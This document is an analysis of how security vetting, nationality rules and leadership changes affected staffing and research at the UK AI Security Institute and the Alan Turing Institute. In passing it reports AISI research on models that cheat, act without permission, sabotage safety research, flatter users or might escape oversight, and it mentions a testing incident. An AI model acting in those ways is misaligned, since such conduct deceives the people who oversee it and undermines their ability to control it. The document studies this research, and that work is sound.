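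A headcount can rise even when many people leave. To grow from 30 researchers to 100 in 22 months, AISI would have needed 70 hires if nobody left, and about 100 if a quarter of its researchers left each year. AISI does not publish its turnover, the nationality or clearance of those who leave, or the number of applicants ruled out by vetting. The evidence on its teams therefore comes mainly from job terms, publications and the accounts of a few senior people.

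AISI hired some of its staff on two-year appointments, so some turnover was certain whatever the vetting rules. The appointments listed in the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) should end in 2027. If many of these people leave then, the end of their appointments will be a more obvious explanation than security rules. The list omits people whose names the regulator withheld for confidentiality, so there may be more of these appointments.

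### Who has led AISI

| Person | Role at AISI | Earlier work | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollie Ilott | Founding director | Prime minister's private office | Promoted within DSIT in August 2025 |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director from autumn 2025 | GCHQ's chief AI officer | Left in August 2026 to return to GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Director from August 2026 | Technology founder and government adviser | In post |
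| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer from August 2026 | Civil servant who led AISI's research unit | In post |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | OpenAI's governance team | Became part-time vice-chair after September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | Google DeepMind | Left in 2026, still advises |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | University of Oxford | Left by late 2026 |

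Beaumont's appointment looked to outsiders like a turn towards the intelligence agencies. Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* that AISI confirmed the appointment only after a journalist asked, and expected him to strengthen the institute's ties with those agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw a step towards defence and away from safety. But Ilott, a career civil servant, still oversaw AISI from his new job, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

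The AI Security Institute published freely under Beaumont. Its blog carried 32 posts from the start of February to 23 July 2026, including work on whether models would sabotage safety research and how people could lose the ability to oversee AI. Beaumont did not bring GCHQ's habits of secrecy to the institute's public research, though he may have changed its classified work, which outsiders could not see.

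His successor, de Zoete, came from politics and business. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that de Zoete took over in August, having helped set up the institute and founded a company that found customers cheaper energy deals. Burnikell had worked for AISI and its predecessor since 2023. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, credits him with setting research strategy and leading the technical teams. By 30 November, AISI was describing both men as its directors in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

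AISI had planned a different pairing in June, when it advertised for a director and a chief research officer to run the institute as equals. The director would handle policy, operations and national security, and needed SC clearance and a nationality that met the ordinary civil service rules. AISI's advert for the scientific post, *Chief Research Officer*, offered £230,000 to £240,000, compared with a maximum of £162,500 for the director, and invited candidates from "a wide range of nationalities". Apart from a criminal record check, the only check it named was BPSS, the basic pre-employment check. AISI was evidently more flexible about nationality for the scientist than for the director. It is unclear who, if anyone, got the scientific post.

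### Why senior researchers left

Irving gave family reasons for leaving AISI. In *Reflections on AISI* he wrote that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area to start a non-profit for alignment research. He called AISI his favourite job so far and thought friction with government had in many ways fallen during his time there. He was staying on as an adviser and encouraging people to apply for his job, so he had reasons to speak well of the institute, but a researcher driven out by secrecy would be unlikely to recommend the work so warmly.

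Leung had split her time between AISI and Downing Street since August 2025, when she became the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 "due to personal circumstances", the Cabinet Office announced. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

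The AI Security Institute has given no reason for Gal's departure. Its careers page now lists him as a former research director, and its *About* page in June 2026 listed only Chris Summerfield in that role, so Gal had probably left by then. He kept his Oxford post throughout, so a plausible guess is that he returned to academic life.

Several early members had left before Peter Kyle renamed the institute. David Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury left within months of joining. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the government's first frontier AI researcher, left in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Because people were already leaving, the later departures are not by themselves evidence that the new security focus drove people out.

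None of the published reasons for leaving concerns vetting, nationality or secrecy. People who leave government are often tactful, and junior staff seldom publish a reason. But the known cases don't support the claim that clearance rules drove AISI's senior researchers away. The top job was much less stable at CAISI in the US, where the director resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

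### A smaller pool of applicants

The job terms of 2025 and 2026 barred some people from applying for some posts. CAISI excluded all non-citizens, and AISI required Developed Vetting (DV) for its chemical and biological team. How many good candidates either institute lost as a result is unknown, because there is no record of people who read the conditions and decided not to apply.

The warning in GovInsider about long clearances came from Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at Britain's AISI. He also said that rigid public sector promotion structures frustrate staff, and that name-blind applications and standardised interview panels can make unusual specialists harder to spot. Removing the clearance rules would not fix those problems. Wallich praised AISI's faster hiring route and said that a sense of mission still attracted strong technical people.

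AISI's growth suggests that its hiring pool was large enough for most of its work. In December 2025, ten months after the renaming, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) described a team "drawn from around the world". Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government on lower pay than companies offer. But most research posts needed only basic checks, so growth in those teams is weak evidence about the chemical and biological team, whose size and unfilled posts AISI does not publish.

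Workforce statistics help a little with the American case. The House Democrats' figure, that more than half of doctorate holders are foreign-born, sets only an upper limit on the share a citizenship rule might exclude, and it doesn't measure how many wanted a government job. To estimate the loss, a researcher would need applications for similar jobs with and without a clearance requirement, along with each job's pay, location and advert date.

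### Delay before new staff can do the work

A delay of a few months matters more on a two-year contract than in a permanent career. If DV takes 95 days, the old British target for most cases, a researcher spends 13% of a 24-month contract without full access. A six-month wait takes up a quarter of the contract. The loss is smaller for people who can start work with SC, as AISI's September 2026 terms allow.

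Nationality can slow hiring even when a post needs no high clearance. Candidates for the chief research officer post who did not meet the civil service rules could use "an alternative appointment route". The AI Security Institute warned that this could delay their start, and it made any offer conditional on the necessary approvals.

Delays with other causes can easily be mistaken for vetting delays. Irving joined AISI in December 2023 but officially started in April 2024. He spent those four months travelling with his family, walking around London and working on a mathematics project. Nobody outside government can calculate the average delay at AISI without start dates and vetting dates for a larger group.

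### Teams divided by clearance

Irving's account is the best first-hand evidence that AISI mixes professions successfully. Some of his favourite experiences were meetings in which machine learning researchers, civil servants, lawyers and policy specialists worked out how the government should deal with AI. At first, he spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. By the end, he spent about 80% of it advising most of the research teams more broadly.

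Other details fit his account. Burnikell, a career civil servant, led the research unit. UK AISI says candidates for the misuse red team can expect to talk to non-technical staff before they get an offer. Wallich and a colleague trained more than 400 civil servants in how advanced AI works.

Mixing professions is different from mixing clearances, however, and Irving did not describe a project that cleared and uncleared colleagues worked on together. AISI now requires DV for every post in one team and only basic checks for most others. The effect of this division on the quality of tests is inferred from how classified results reach uncleared staff, often as a score without further detail. AISI has not published an example of a test that went wrong for this reason.

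Dividing a team by clearance also makes it more vulnerable to turnover. Suppose three engineers have DV and each leaves after 24 months. It takes four months to recruit a replacement and another three to get that person cleared, so each place is empty for seven months out of every 31, or 23% of the time. Without the vetting, it would be empty for four months out of 28, or 14%. The institute could reduce the gap by clearing a spare engineer in advance, but it would be paying someone with a scarce clearance to do work that didn't need it.

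### Publication and outside collaboration

Closer links with the security agencies did not stop the AI Security Institute from publishing. Its blog lists 23 posts for 2024, 33 for 2025 and 41 for 2026 up to 26 October. The number of researchers grew faster than the number of posts, so publication per researcher may have fallen, but the comparison is rough because posts range from partnership announcements of a few paragraphs to summaries of a year of experiments.

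The subjects of the 2026 posts are more revealing:

- Seven measured models' hacking skills, including those of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3.
- Eight dealt with models that cheat, act without permission or might escape human oversight, and two of these concerned the incident in AISI's own cyber testing.
- Only two were about biology, and AISI published both on 26 October.

One of the biology posts tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models makes them safer. The other examined whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. A team that requires DV can evidently publish useful research. But neither post measured how much a named chatbot would help someone make a weapon, whereas AISI published that kind of result for hacking. The difference fits AISI's stated policy of giving few details about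 its chemical and biological work.

DSIT reported that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, but the institute has published separate results for only a small fraction of them. Possible reasons include secrecy about threats and contracts with developers, though an outsider cannot tell which applies to a given unpublished report.

AISI's outside collaboration grew. In 2026 it announced partnerships with Microsoft and the voice AI company ElevenLabs, agreed to cooperate with Germany and Australia, and funded 60 alignment projects elsewhere. It also released more of its testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its main testing tool. According to Transformer, the British and American governments promised in September 2025 to exchange staff between their institutes, a firmer commitment than their 2024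 promise to explore the idea. Their joint work is harder to assess because neither government has said how many people moved.

Parliament had more trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. On 7 September, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his committee of MPs had asked to meet the institute in July and was still waiting for confirmation almost two months later. AISI then offered a date when members would be away. The institute was changing directors that summer, so disorganisation explains the delay at least as well as secrecy does.

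### Change of research topics

The clearest documented loss is the work on bias and discrimination, which Kyle, as minister, removed from AISI's remit. None of the 41 posts in 2026 is about either subject. Security vetting did not cause this, since testing a model for racial bias needs no secrets, and Kyle could have made the change without altering any clearance rule.

AISI otherwise continued to research subjects beyond security. In February 2026 it published a pilot study, conducted with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises productivity in ordinary office tasks. In April it reported that the way people phrase a question affects how much a model flatters them, and in June it tested whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. It also kept large programmes on alignment and control. The evidence shows that AISI dropped one subject and added others, and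 there is little sign that threat research displaced everything else.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, came under much more direct pressure. It had worked on health, the environment and defence since 2015. In July 2025 Kyle proposed that it shift towards defence, national security and "sovereignty", meaning AI abilities that Britain controls itself. The minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that the institute was independent and was handling the change internally (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*).

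The Turing Institute's independence was limited because the government paid for much of its work. Kyle warned that it could lose £100 million of public funding unless it did more for defence, according to BusinessCloud. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK govs defence security and sovereignty AI* reported that the chief executive, Jean Innes, and the chair, Doug Gurr, soon promised to "step up" defence and security work and set up a senior working group of officials and Turing staff.

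Staff were already unhappy, and some took a whistleblowing complaint to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities. On 4 September Innes announced that she would step down, after about two years in charge, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). In Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, one employee argued that her departure alone would not fix the Turing, because some board members and executives had been there for many years before her.

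That complaint was about management, so it is hard to blame everything on the defence policy. Times Higher Education reported that the Turing was also replacing many projects with a smaller number under a "transformation programme". Some work would have ended under that programme even if Kyle had never written to the institute. The number of projects closed specifically to make room for defence is unknown.

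By 2026 clearances were a normal part of the Turing's defence recruitment, as three of its adverts show.

| Post | Clearance | Contract | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive security researcher, London, closing June | Must be eligible for DV | Two years | £45,505 to £51,465 |
| Researcher on infrastructure cyber security, London, closing September | Must be eligible for SC | One year | £45,505 to £51,241 |
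| Senior researcher for national security partners, Cheltenham, closing October | Must be eligible for DV, preferably already held | Permanent | £82,500 plus a clearance allowance |

The first two posts paid almost the same, although far fewer people could get DV. The Alan Turing Institute also warned in the June advert that its security partners could restrict a post because of a candidate's nationality, former nationalities, foreign connections or place of birth. Someone born in Tehran who had been British since childhood could therefore meet the ten-year residence expectation and still be turned down. Every applicant for the Cheltenham post also had to give their nationality at birth and the town where they were born.

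The SC post was on a project to protect ageing industrial computers that engineers cannot safely update. The Alan Turing Institute did not ask its applicants for these details of birth and former nationality. The institute was also advertising jobs in fundamental research that August, so it had not turned entirely to defence work. However, a list of vacancies from June had six research posts in defence and national security and two in environmental work.

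The comparison with AISI has limits. AISI is part of a government department. Ministers set its remit, its permanent staff are civil servants, and civil service nationality rules apply to many of its posts. The Turing is a charity with its own trustees, so Kyle could influence it only through persuasion and money, and its staff could complain to an outside regulator. It was also an established body that dropped work people had joined to do. AISI was only fifteen months old when Kyle renamed it, and most of its researchers already worked on dangerous capabilities. A demand for security work is likely to do more damage where it displaces an existing programme.

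### Whether security ties help the researchers

Supporters of integration argue that researchers inside government learn what real attackers are trying to do and can reach the people who decide how to respond. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with American weapons specialists is an example of the first benefit, because the company could not have written the list of warning signs alone. Ministers describe AISI in similar terms. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the institute works with the national security community and government experts.

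Irving's examples support the second benefit but suggest that it depends less on secrets. In his first few days at AISI, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises AI companies made at a May 2024 summit. He had influence because he understood the technology and worked for the government. He also pointed to AISI's results on Mythos, which British officials and other governments took up widely, and AISI published those results openly.

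National-security work makes an institute less independent. The AI Now Institute warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that superficial checks done in the name of security could clear systems that aren't ready, and it called for evaluation without industry partnerships. AISI depends on companies for models and on security agencies for knowledge of threats, so it has reason to avoid upsetting either group. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see it as a possible "honest broker" between countries because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Closer ties with American and British intelligence would make that role harder.

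A defender of security ties could argue that an independent tester with no knowledge of the threats may carefully measure the wrong thing. This argument is persuasive for biological weapons, where the difficult steps are often secret, but much weaker for agent hijacking, cheating or flattery, which researchers can study with public methods. Security ties are therefore more useful to the teams that already require DV clearance than to the rest of the institute.

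### Whether the rules drive out foreigners and independent work

The case against integration is stronger in the United States than in Britain. CAISI's citizenship rule excludes foreign researchers from work that involves no secrets, and a separate dispute at NIST led some foreign scientists to leave before anyone had settled the policy. In Britain, AISI kept most technical posts open to nearly all nationalities and published more each year. It lost senior people, but those who gave reasons for leaving cited ones unrelated to vetting.

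Critics can fairly reply that these signs would miss the most likely kind of loss, which is talented researchers who never apply because they expect secrecy. AISI might have grown to 150 researchers without a reputation for secrecy, and nobody can rule this out from a headcount. But pay could also keep researchers from applying, and it is a more obvious deterrent when companies offer some candidates millions. The critics' argument would be stronger if AISI's open teams, which need only basic checks, also began to struggle to recruit foreigners.

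Independent work is also at risk because even a fully vetted institute can lose access to models, as the White House request of September 2026 showed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that AISI rely less on early access and work more on setting standards for companies that check AI systems and on studying how to verify what AI agents have done. Much of that work doesn't require secrets or unreleased models, so a mixed team could do it.

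### Whether clearance by post avoids most of the loss

AISI sets clearance post by post, which probably explains how it could grow while keeping a team with developed vetting (DV). If it required DV for all of its 100 or so technical posts, every team would lose most of its recent arrivals to Britain. Requiring DV only where it expects people to handle secrets limits that loss to a small part of the institute.

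Varying clearance requirements by job helps mixed teams only if citizenship rules vary with them. CAISI's jobs also range from needing no clearance to needing TS/SCI, but foreigners cannot hold even those that need none. An American institute that wanted the same benefit as the British one would have to change who may work there as well as who needs a clearance.

The scheme is awkward for the most senior posts. AISI's chief research officer would be responsible for all of the institute's scientific work and would advise the national security community, yet the advert listed only BPSS, with further vetting depending on the role. A foreign scientist who had just moved to London would usually not have lived in the UK long enough for SC. That person could lead the science but could not freely read the results of its most sensitive tests, and would have to rely on a cleared deputy to judge the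 quality of those tests. If AISI instead required a high clearance, foreign researchers could join the institute but could not hold its senior scientific job.

Managers can also require clearance for work that doesn't need it, as AISI probably did by including the study of AI use in its October 2025 chemical and biological job. A small team may still reasonably prefer people who can do everything, since two half-time jobs are hard to fill and an uncleared researcher would miss some of the discussion. A tiered system therefore avoids more loss when managers divide the work carefully before writing the advert.
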